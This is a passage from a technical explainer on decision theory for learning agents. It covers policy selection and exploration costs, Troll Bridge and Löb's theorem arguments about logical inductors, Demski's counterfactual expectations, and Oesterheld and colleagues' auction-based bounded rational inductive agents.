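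Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) is more critical ("UDT" stands for updateless decision theory). Logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after only a short time. An early market could choose the policy of waiting and letting a later market decide, but only if it recognises how poor its own beliefs are, and nothing ensures that it will.

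Most of the criticism concerns what happens when several such agents meet. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that commits early to driving straight beats an opponent that reacts to it. If both agents try to commit first, each must choose before it understands the other, and Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action, and the race leaves less time to do it.

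Two agents also have to end up in the same equilibrium, a combination of strategies that neither would gain by leaving on its own. Most accounts of how players find one rely on the players learning from repeated play, real or imagined. An agent that chooses before it has learned anything gives up this way of reaching an equilibrium. Repetition has a drawback too, because the folk theorem of game theory shows that repeated games have a great many equilibria, some of them very bad. The agents also cannot count on starting from the same beliefs, because an agent choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance" cannot see which veil the others have chosen.

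Demski still thinks an agent should choose its policy before learning ordinary facts about the world. He doubts that the same holds for facts the agent could work out by thinking, though he is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. He suggests that an agent might learn when to ignore information instead of following a fixed rule. One commenter doubts that a complete solution exists, since the best strategy in a game with several players depends on who the other players are.

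### A million policies

Even with a good f, the agent needs trials of every policy on its list. Two actions and 20 possible observations give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Suppose the agent explores on 1% of rounds and gives every policy an equal share. It then tries a given policy with probability

0.01 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0000000095,

or about once in 105 million rounds. At one round per second, this is once in 3.3 years. Random draws repeat some policies before they reach others, so trying all of them at least once would take about 1.5 billion rounds, or 48 years. With 30 observations instead of 20, the agent would try a given policy once in about 3,400 years.

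The agent could try to work out a policy's value without waiting for a trial, but then it has to divide by the same small probability. Take a policy that is worth 10. The numerator of the ratio formula is 10 × 0.0000000095, or about one ten-millionth. If the agent's estimate of the numerator is wrong by one in a million, the value is wrong by

0.000001 ÷ 0.0000000095 ≈ 105.

The policy then seems to be worth about −95 or 115, and an agent that estimates −95 does not try it until the next random trial. To get the value right to within 0.1, the agent would have to know the numerator to about one part in a billion. More exploration does not help enough, because even if the agent explored on every round, an error of one in a million in the numerator would still put the value off by slightly more than 1.

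*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) contains a general theorem about estimating a quantity given a condition. An optimal estimator is an efficient algorithm that estimates the answers to a class of mathematical questions, with an average squared error that no other efficient algorithm can noticeably improve on. Suppose one optimal estimator estimates whether a condition holds, and another estimates a quantity that counts as 0 whenever the condition fails. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an optimal estimate of the quantity given the condition, but the error the theorem allows is inversely proportional to the condition's probability.

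The construction in the theorem keeps the ratio within the range of possible values. If payoffs lie between −10 and 10, an estimate of −95 becomes −10 and 115 becomes 10. This reduces the error, but the policy worth 10 can still end up with the lowest possible value. If the estimated probability is exactly 0, the construction returns the highest possible value. An agent using this rule would want to try every policy it had ruled out, much as Benson-Tilsen's agent is safe when it starts its search with the highest payout. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer the highest value, since its proof would work with any value in the range, because each gives 0 when multiplied by 0.

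Another theorem in the paper is more encouraging. If it is hard enough to find out that a condition is false, so that its estimated probability stays above a suitable lower bound, any two optimal estimators of the conditional value nearly agree on average, even when the condition is false. An agent with limited computing power could therefore have a well-defined value for a policy it will not adopt, as long as it cannot easily tell that it won't. But the probabilities of all the policies must add up to 1, so with a million policies, any lower bound that covers them all can be at most one in a million.

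### When forty values are enough

In many problems, the payoff depends only on the observation and the action the agent actually takes. With 20 observations and two actions, the agent can then evaluate all of the million or so policies by learning 40 values, without trying each policy separately. The value of any policy is the average of the 20 values it selects, weighted by how likely each observation is. In the example with the lamp and the two bills, four values are enough to work out that "five on red, ten on green" is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.50, even if the agent has never used that policy.

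Suppose the 20 observations are equally likely and the agent explores single actions on 1% of rounds. It then randomly tries any given action on any given observation about once in 4,000 rounds, instead of once in 105 million. Errors also grow much less, since dividing an error of one in a million by 1/4,000 gives 0.004.

This shortcut fails when someone responds to the policy as a whole. In the card game between Alice and Bob, hiding a high card costs Alice 25 cents if she would also have hidden a low card, and a dollar if she would have shown the low card. So she can't learn a single value for "hide a high card" and reuse it. In an extreme case, a predictor might pay only an agent whose 20 responses all match a secret list. An agent that tried any other policy would then learn only that the policy was wrong.

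Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly of this kind. Most of a driverless car's surroundings respond to what the car does, and only some drivers respond to its general driving style. An agent that knew which parts of its policy others respond to could learn the rest from single actions and save its policy trials for those parts.

A designer can also restrict the agent to a small class of policies. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on only a few key beliefs, though Demski does not know how to pick them. Suppose the 20 observations are 20 levels of confidence that the other player will cooperate, and the agent considers only policies that cooperate at or above some level. There are 21 of these, counting the one that never cooperates, and the agent tries each about once in 2,100 rounds. The other 1,048,555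 policies have probability 0 because the designer left them out. If the best policy is to cooperate at high and low levels but not in between, the agent never tries it and so never gets a value for it.

A list of policies, however long, can also leave out the best option if none of the policies randomise. Bell and colleagues use the problem of Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and waits there. If avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0, a traveller who always goes to the same city gets 0, while one who tosses a coin to choose gets 5 on average, even if Death knows about the coin.

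*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that selects from a restricted class of policies that does include randomising. In Newcomb's problem, it calculates the value of each of a set of candidate probabilities of taking one box, and adopts the best. The closed box holds 10 or nothing, and the open box holds 1. With a predictor of accuracy α, always taking one box yields 10α and always taking both yields 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better if α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent made the better choice both above and below this accuracy.

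The agent has no trouble valuing policies it does not adopt, because its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy as functions of the policy. Aryal and colleagues note that it has nothing left to learn in this problem. Their agent also handles only problems in which the situation does not change. If it considered eleven probabilities for each of 20 observations, it would have to compare 11²⁰ policies, or roughly 670 billion billion.

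### Policies for a whole lifetime

The number of policies grows even faster when an agent acts repeatedly. If it makes five choices and sees one of two observations between consecutive choices, it may have to act in any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. With two actions available in each, it has 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. With ten choices, it has 2¹⁰²³.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend evidential choice to such an agent. Let h be the history so far, e the next observation and m the last step of the agent's lifetime. An action-evidential agent uses only its next action a as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent uses everything it would do from step t until the end:

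- action-evidential: P(e | h, a)
- policy-evidential: P(e | h, π from step t to step m).

Both agents weight the utility of each possible observation by these probabilities, add the value of what follows, and work out the best plan one step at a time.

Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents act differently in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor now to test for the parasite and remove it. Later, the agent might meet a kitten, and petting it would be evidence of having the parasite. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It takes this as evidence that it is healthy, even though it may never meet a kitten, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent does not count its response to a kitten as evidence until it meets one, so it sees the doctor.

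The policy-evidential agent does not commit to a policy in advance. If it could look into the closed box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, it would avoid looking, because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. An updateless agent could look and still take one box.

Planning step by step also protects the policy-evidential agent from a serious mistake. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and the agent believes that if it rains, it will open an umbrella with probability 0.99 and dance with probability 0.01. Sun is worth 10, rain with an umbrella 5, and rain with dancing 0. Under their definition, the event "dance if it rains" consists of all the sunny histories, which have total probability 0.5, and the rainy histories in which the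 agent dances, which have total probability 0.005.

| Policy | Probability of sun given the policy | Value given the policy | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella if it rains | 0.503 | 7.51 | 7.50 |
| Dance if it rains | 0.990 | 9.90 | 5.00 |

An agent that scored these two policies once and committed to the higher-scoring one would choose to dance. Everitt and colleagues' agent does not, because it chooses again when it is raining, and the umbrella is then clearly better.

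A selector that treats the whole policy as the output of its decision procedure avoids this mistake without planning again, but the probabilities it divides by are much smaller. If an agent with 20 possible observations considers both actions equally likely on each, its behaviour on one round agrees with any given policy half the time, while the probability that its procedure outputs that exact policy is one in 1,048,576.

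When the agent's lifetime is infinite, policies typically have probability zero on either reading. The probability of following a policy is the product of the probabilities of following it at each step. If the agent is 99% confident at each step that it will follow the policy, the probability of following it for 100 steps is about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000, and for infinitely many steps it is 0. The product stays above 0 only if the chances of departing from the policy shrink fast enough. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent follows the policy forever with probability 0.29.

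Very few policies can have this advantage. At most ten policies can each have a probability of at least 1/10 of being the agent's output, at most a hundred can each have at least 1/100, and so on. All the policies with positive probability therefore fit on a numbered list. The infinite sequences of two actions do not fit on any such list, so almost all of them get probability 0 whatever the agent believes. Exploration cannot change this, because it only redistributes a total probability of 1. Even on a numbered list, infinitely many policies cannot all have equal positive probabilities, so the agent tries some of them arbitrarily rarely.

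## Troll Bridge: a problem that punishes exploration

The chicken rule and random exploration both protect an agent from bad values by making it willing to take an option for no good reason. That willingness does harm in the Troll Bridge problem, which Sam Eisenstat devised and Abram Demski described in the standard account, *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. What counts as a dumb reason depends on how the agent works.

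| Agent | Wading | Safe crossing | Explosion | The troll acts if the agent crosses and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for proofs | 0 | 10 | −10 | its logic is inconsistent |
| Uses probabilities and a chicken rule | 0 | 10 | −10 | it crossed because it gave crossing probability 0 |
| Logical inductor that explores | 5 | 10 | 0 | it crossed because it was exploring |

### Why the proof-searching agent expects an explosion

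The first agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and tries the best payoffs first, which protects it from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem:

```
A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "if A() = wade then U() = 10":  return wade
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0":  return cross
    otherwise: return wade
```

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

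1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
3. The payoff cannot have two values, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. A false statement implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing pays 10. PA can check that this proof exists, and the first line of the code then tells it that the agent crosses.
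5. PA has proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves B, B is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a better payoff for crossing, so it wades. (Demski's write-up first supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. The order used here avoids the difficulty, and steps 3 and 4 follow a derivation that another commenter supplied.)

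Demski does not blame this agent for wading, because a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot establish that the bridge is safe. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it seems the agent should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if its choice could determine whether arithmetic is consistent.

Eisenstat's original version, published in 2015 as *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. It was a reply to Scott Garrabrant's proposal to use proof lengths to tell what would really follow from an action. In Eisenstat's example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, of length n or less, that action 1 yields 10. PA can prove both that action 1 yields 0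 and that it yields 10, because the agent doesn't take it. But the length of the proof for 0 grows like the logarithm of n, while any proof for 10 is longer than n, so the shorter proof gives the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports that a revised version of the proposal also failed, on another counterexample by Eisenstat.

Eisenstat objects that the argument runs "causally backwards". The result of the proof search causes the agent's action, but the argument goes from the action back to what the search must have found. That inference is valid for an agent that has acted. Eisenstat thinks that to predict what an action would cause, one should cut the link from the action back to its own causes, as researchers do in causal models. He adds that logic has no good counterpart to this operation yet.

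A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that the result depends on the last line of the agent's code, and that the proof would fail if the agent crossed by default. Demski replied that the troll could also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though he had not checked the new proof in detail. If it works, the agent no longer seems to control the consistency of arithmetic, but it still rejects crossing because of a circular argument that crossing would show it to be insane.

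### A risk the agent cannot weigh

An agent that reasons with probabilities should be able to cross as a calculated risk. If crossing safely pays 10 and an explosion pays −10, crossing beats wading whenever the chance of an explosion is below one half. Demski gives such an agent beliefs that assign probability 0 to anything PA can refute. The agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and wades if it assigns probability 0 to wading. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher conditional expected utility, wading if there is a tie.

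Suppose again that PA proves B and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it assigns crossing an expected utility of −10, which is worse than wading. It must then have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, which the troll punishes. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is therefore provable, so the agent values crossing at −10 and wades.

The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion cost only 0.000001, an agent that thought it 99% likely would still expect to gain about 0.1 by crossing. Demski's agent refuses because it is certain that there would be an explosion if it crossed, whatever probability it gives to its own logic being inconsistent. If its logic is consistent, it never assigns probability 0 to crossing, so the troll would never have acted. Demski thinks both the reasoning and the decision are wrong here.

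Commenters asked whether an agent that doesn't know every logical truth could avoid the problem by crossing on a rough estimate that the bridge is 99% safe, without proving anything. Demski answered that such an agent becomes certain of B once it finds the proof. One commenter replied that the proof assumes the agent believes everything provable, including what it hasn't yet proved. If "provable" covers only what the agent can find a proof of, the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski agreed that the argument needs this restriction, and relied on the version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. He conceded that this version needs extra assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

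### How experience of safe crossings fails

In the version for logical inductors, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of its exploration clause. If the agent starts out thinking that crossing is bad, it crosses only when it explores, so every crossing ends in an explosion, which confirms its belief.

An agent that starts out with good beliefs crosses deliberately and receives 10 each time. Demski nevertheless expects it to stop one day, after it finds a proof that crossing is bad. He gives the argument for the two-stage design, in which an early market, run for f(n) steps on round n, chooses a policy for using the late market's prices. Let Bₙ be the statement "if the agent crosses on round n, it gets 0". Demski's sketch goes as follows:

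1. Suppose the early market has a proof of Bₙ, and suppose the agent crosses on round n.
2. The agent is either exploring or following the policy that the early market prefers.
3. If n is large enough, the early market's beliefs respect the proof. It values crossing at about 0 and wading at 5, so it prefers a policy that wades.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
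5. So if the early market has a proof of Bₙ, Bₙ is true. By Löb's theorem, Bₙ is provable for all large enough n.

The earlier successes do not contradict this conclusion, because they all happened on smaller rounds. Once the agent stops crossing deliberately, it crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion, so its new evidence is consistent with the proof. If it explores on 1% of rounds and tosses a coin on those rounds to decide whether to cross, it earns about 4.98 per round, compared with about 9.93 if it had gone on crossing deliberately.

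In other problems, a slower-growing f helps because the early market chooses before it learns something harmful. In Troll Bridge, it only delays the discovery. If the early market took 100 steps to take the proof into account and f(n) were the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent would stop crossing at about round 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, but until then a market that had run for fewer than 100 steps would choose its policies. Keeping f constant would prevent the discovery, but then the early market would never improve. Demski wrote in 2017 that he was "fairly sure" policy selection fails on this problem, though he had not checked the proof in detail.

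All these agents have a chicken rule or something like it. Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because an agent needs such a rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule also enables the proof that stops the agent from crossing.

### A rich trader who wants to cross

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the argument as applied to logical inductors. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he warned that the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem both need great care. He suggested considering a trader that has 90% of the market's initial money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that a proof would bankrupt this trader at once if the market became certain of a statement as soon as it was proved. He expected a similar result in a market that only becomes confident quickly, but admitted that the difference might block the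 proof.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) works through Christiano's question with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying put and 0 for an explosion. It concludes that a market that jumps to certainty probably fails, and that the standard logical inductor apparently can too. The standard algorithm limits a trader's purchases by how much it could lose in the cases not yet ruled out. Shares in a proved statement cannot lose money in any of those cases, so the limit no longer applies to them. A small trader can therefore wait for a proof that crossing is bad, then place the largest order it can specify and outweigh the rich trader. Such a proof would stop the agent from crossing deliberately, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

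The same loophole affects the rich trader who kept the agent taking the five in the five-and-ten problem. If a proof appears that the ten pays 10, a small trader can outbid the rich one, and the agent takes the ten. *Passing Troll Bridge* therefore rejects the earlier proof that some logical inductors take the five forever. It conjectures that the order in which proofs appear could lead any logical inductor to settle on either bill.

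The post's remedy is to limit how many shares a trader can buy or sell at one time, even when it cannot lose. The designer adds a rich "enforcer" trader, which buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. Staying put is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps crossing as long as the price stays above 50 cents. To push the price lower, other traders would have to sell more shares than the enforcer can buy. Each share sells for at most 51 cents and pays $1 unless the crossing was an exploration. If 1% of crossings are explorations, the sellers lose at least 48 cents per share on average. The enforcer could keep the agent crossing even if a proof appeared that crossing is bad. The proof would then not make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

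This solution has several gaps. It assumes the results of crossings do not arrive in an order that favours bad news. It also relies on an unproved claim that traders who make losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up with it. The modified market is also not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on statements that have already been settled. According to the post, the market keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper, but the solution is "horribly hacky" and a proper one would probably drop exploration steps entirely.

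In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects to solutions that loosen the connection between proofs and beliefs. Traders can make free money from a market that lags behind its proofs, so by the usual standards, tightening the connection improves the market's beliefs. But in Troll Bridge, tightening it would make the agent stop crossing. Demski sees no principled reason to leave the connection loose in just this case.

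### Whether the troll is unfair

*Musings on Exploration* rejects Troll Bridge as an argument against exploration, because a troll could punish nearly any method of learning. For instance, the troll could blow up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a bonus for rarely tried options, or when it expects to learn a lot from crossing. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual." Randomised trials are a basic way to find out what causes what, and no learner can be expected to do well where trying things out is punished.

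Demski agrees that a troll can mislead an ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning. But whether this learner fails depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses deliberately, gets its reward and keeps crossing. He proposes two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs are, and it must still seem that the agent could simply cross and be fine. A troll could make every reinforcement learner fail by also punishing any learner that crosses without a record of successful crossings. No learner could then build up such a record, so the problem passes the first test but not the second.

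The charge of unfairness is more convincing against the version with exploration than against the other two. An agent that explores does sometimes cross for a bad reason, and the troll then blows up the bridge. The agent with a chicken rule never crosses for a bad reason if its logic is consistent, so it gives up the crossing to avoid an explosion that would not have happened. The two cases may also differ mathematically. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 0.95", so high confidence that crossing is bad cannot replace a proof in these arguments.

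### Whether the agent is right to wade

Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the first agent's reasoning is sane because the agent has correctly worked out what kind of agent it is. On this view, the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed.

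Demski compares the agent to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. In the discussion he concedes that someone whose play varies from day to day may reasonably take a dumb-looking move as a sign of a bad day. The mistake is to reason in a circle, thinking a move is dumb only because bad moves would follow it and expecting bad moves only because the move is dumb.

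He allows that the proof-searching agent may be more like the player who has independent evidence. That agent never takes risks and cannot know that crossing is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. This reasoning does not apply to the agent with probabilities, which could cross as a reasonable gamble. Another commenter says that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use that expectation to decide whether to cross.

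Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. There, a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking seems forced to abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The agent at the bridge creates the correlation that the usual story simply assumes, since the proof that crossing is bad works only because the agent would act on it.

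One commenter proposed that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski answered that the agent would need a rule for when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. If it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful, it would have no way of discovering the mistake.

### The betting argument

Troll Bridge seems to support theories that evaluate an option by what it would bring about, separately from what it would be evidence for. In a 2021 post, Demski calls the first value the counterfactual expectation and the second the conditional expectation. He does not simply adopt such a theory, because he thinks a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose two values differ.

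Newcomb's problem illustrates this, with a perfect predictor, 1 in the open box and 10 or nothing in the closed one. Suppose the agent thinks it 40% likely that it will take one box. Its conditional expectation for doing so is 10. If it reasons causally, it thinks the closed box is full with probability 0.4 whatever it does, so its counterfactual expectation is 4. A bookmaker could then proceed as follows, with stakes too small to affect the choice:

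1. Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker sells it a bet for 9 cents. The bet pays one cent per unit of utility if the agent takes one box, and the bookmaker refunds the price if it takes both. The agent expects 10 cents given that it takes one box, so it buys.
2. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 5 cents if the agent takes one box. By its causal calculation, the bet would bring only 4 cents, so the agent accepts.
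3. If the agent takes one box, it has lost 4 cents, whatever the box contains. If it takes both, it gets its refund and comes out even.

The agent cannot gain from these trades and loses whenever it takes one box, so the bookmaker can profit only if the agent sometimes takes one box. If the agent is certain not to, the first bet is always refunded, and there is no conditional expectation to compare with. The argument therefore constrains the values of an agent that explores, but it allows any value for a policy with zero probability.

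### Values that need not follow a proof

Demski's proposal uses this freedom. He wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional expectations in situations that really occur, without being calculated from those conditional expectations. The two can then differ in a hypothetical situation, such as the one assumed at the start of the argument from Löb's theorem.

Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. Now suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent can then cross because crossing looks best, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem gives no such proof. The conditional expectation therefore also stays at 10. Since the two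 expectations actually agree, the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski thinks this would spoil the problem, because it would punish every agent that does not reason evidentially, and evidential agents don't cross anyway. It is harder to explain where the 10 comes from. The example assumes it, but a usable theory has to explain how an agent could learn such values and correct them.

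Demski starts his answer from Eisenstat's idea of treating counterfactual beliefs much as probability theory treats ordinary ones. The axioms of probability determine which combinations of beliefs are coherent, but not which beliefs are correct. Under the "subjective theory of counterfactuals", there is likewise no single correct account of what would follow from an untaken action, and the aim is only to find rules of coherence. The most permissive version has one basic rule: if an agent believes that A would happen if B did, and B happens, then A must happen too. This version has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and the agent experiments only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh any loss from experimenting.

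This version can pass Troll Bridge, but Demski rejects it because of the betting argument and because it seems to learn badly. In the same small Newcomb problem, suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. Some traders reason causally and value one box at 5 and both at 6. Others value them at 10 and 1, which is what the agent will receive for each choice. The agent takes one box and gets 10. The causal traders conclude that the closed box was full, so taking both would have brought 11. Their conclusion can't be tested, because the agent didn't take both. The traders who valued that option at 1 probably lose their money, although they were right.

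If the bets on taking both boxes were refunded instead, the causal traders' only relevant prediction would be the 5 for taking one box, and they would have lost on it. Demski therefore prefers conditional bets. But a conditional bet built from ordinary shares follows the ratio formula. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion makes shares in "the agent crosses and there is no explosion" worthless. The conditional probability of an explosion then rises to 1, and the agent refuses to cross.

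Demski suggests a "basic" conditional bet, a separate contract with its own price instead of a combination of shares. A trader who trusted the proof and bet on an explosion would make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If crossings keep turning out well, the price could stay low despite the proof. This means rejecting the ratio formula even where the denominator is positive, which goes further than Hájek's objection. In 2021 he had not constructed such a market, and he left open whether one with the properties he wants exists.

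Even if it does, he expects the agent will also need a chicken rule, because bets on options it never takes would still be void. The rule should do no harm at the bridge, since the agent could now also cross for a good reason.

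## Testing promises instead of conditioning

Bets on an option that the agent never takes are void, so traders can undervalue the option forever without losing money. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose an agent that estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, so it needs no values for untaken options. The agent ignores low predictions about other options and tries an option when a prediction about it is high.

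### Two requirements

The agent faces a long series of decisions. In round t it picks an option, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and then receives a reward rₜ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward hₜ, much as a chess adviser might suggest a knight move and say that it will bring 0.6 points on average.

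A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must fall to 0 or below as T grows.
- **Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if hₜ is higher than eₜ. If this happens infinitely often, there must be a set M of test rounds, in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The record of the hypothesis at round T is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test rounds before T. Looked at in the rounds where the hypothesis outpromises the agent, this record must fall without limit.

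Without the first requirement, the agent could always estimate 1, and no hypothesis could promise more. Without the second, it could always take the worst option and give an accurate, low estimate. Neither requirement mentions the probability that the agent takes an option, so the division by zero does not arise.

One test changes a record by at most 1, so a record can fall without limit only over infinitely many tests. A hypothesis that keeps making false promises therefore always remains eligible for further tests, though they may become rarer and rarer. If a hypothesis always keeps its promises, its record never drops below 0, and it can outpromise the agent only finitely many times.

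### An auction for each decision

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0, and the agent holds an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and states the winning bid as its own estimate.
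3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In the paper's example, the hypothesis in place i on the list gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity, so the hypothesis can always save enough to bid again. But the total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero, which limits how much the agent can overestimate on average.

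In the five-and-ten problem, let a reward of 1 stand for $20, so the five is worth 0.25 and the ten 0.5. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the five and promises 0.25, the third recommends the ten and promises 0.5, and the others bid nothing. The first hypothesis wins the tie in round 1.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
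| 2 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.254 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

In round 6, the third hypothesis has accumulated just enough to win. It pays 0.254 and receives 0.5, so from then on it can bid its full promise, and the agent keeps taking the ten.

The wealthy trader that keeps a logical inductor choosing the five would go bankrupt in this auction. To keep the agent from taking the ten, a hypothesis has to bid at least 0.5 for the five, which pays only 0.25. It would lose at least 0.25 each round, so a starting fortune of 100 would run out within about 400 rounds. A hypothesis that values the ten at −90 can only recommend the five and promise 0.25, so it loses the auction.

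### What the agent can count on

The example is a case of a general theorem, which assumes that the list contains every efficiently computable hypothesis. Suppose that in each round, an efficient program can identify an option and a number Lₜ such that the agent receives at least Lₜ if it takes that option. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The proof considers the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Its record never drops below 0, so the agent's estimate is at least Lₜ in all but finitely many rounds. The agent also does not overestimate, so the bound on its estimates gives the bound on its average reward. With the two bills, Lₜ is 0.5, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the five falls to zero.

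The condition applies only to rounds in which the agent takes the option. A similar theorem covers lotteries, where a hypothesis can promise the average payoff minus a small margin. Another covers bets on things that are fixed but too hard to compute, such as distant digits of π.

The promises matter because the tests may be unrepresentative. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. One rule picks the highest number, and another picks the lowest number above one half, if there is one. If the agent tries the first rule on the pair 0.1 and 0.4, and the second on 0.6 and 0.9, the second rule looks better because it earns 0.6 while the first earns 0.4. A hypothesis that uses the first rule can promise 0.4 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, so it is not penalized for an unlucky choice of test rounds.

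The auction always needs more computing power than its hypotheses use, though only a little more. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it needs more with a hypothesis that computes the agent's choice, recommends something else and promises a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommends. The list must therefore exclude any hypothesis that can predict the agent in this way. Random exploration has a similar condition, since the agent's market must not be able to predict when a trial will happen.

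### Predictors and other players

Oesterheld and colleagues use a problem in which the untaken option always looks better. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second contains a reward of 1 if the agent takes the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the first option appears to miss a reward of 1 each time, but it would have received 0 if it had taken the second. By the theorem on guaranteed rewards, a bounded rational inductive agent takes the first option in almost every round.

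Most theories of bandit problems would count the missed reward as "regret", the difference between what a learner got and what another choice would have paid with the rewards held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a version of Newcomb's problem. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the agent's probability of taking A, and option B pays p/4 more than A. Always taking A yields 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking B yields 0.25 with no regret, so an agent that minimises regret gets the lowest possible reward.

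A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take one box in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction matches the choice. This is also the correct choice under evidential decision theory. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) had already shown that a simpler learner of this general kind follows that theory. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied cannot settle on taking one box.

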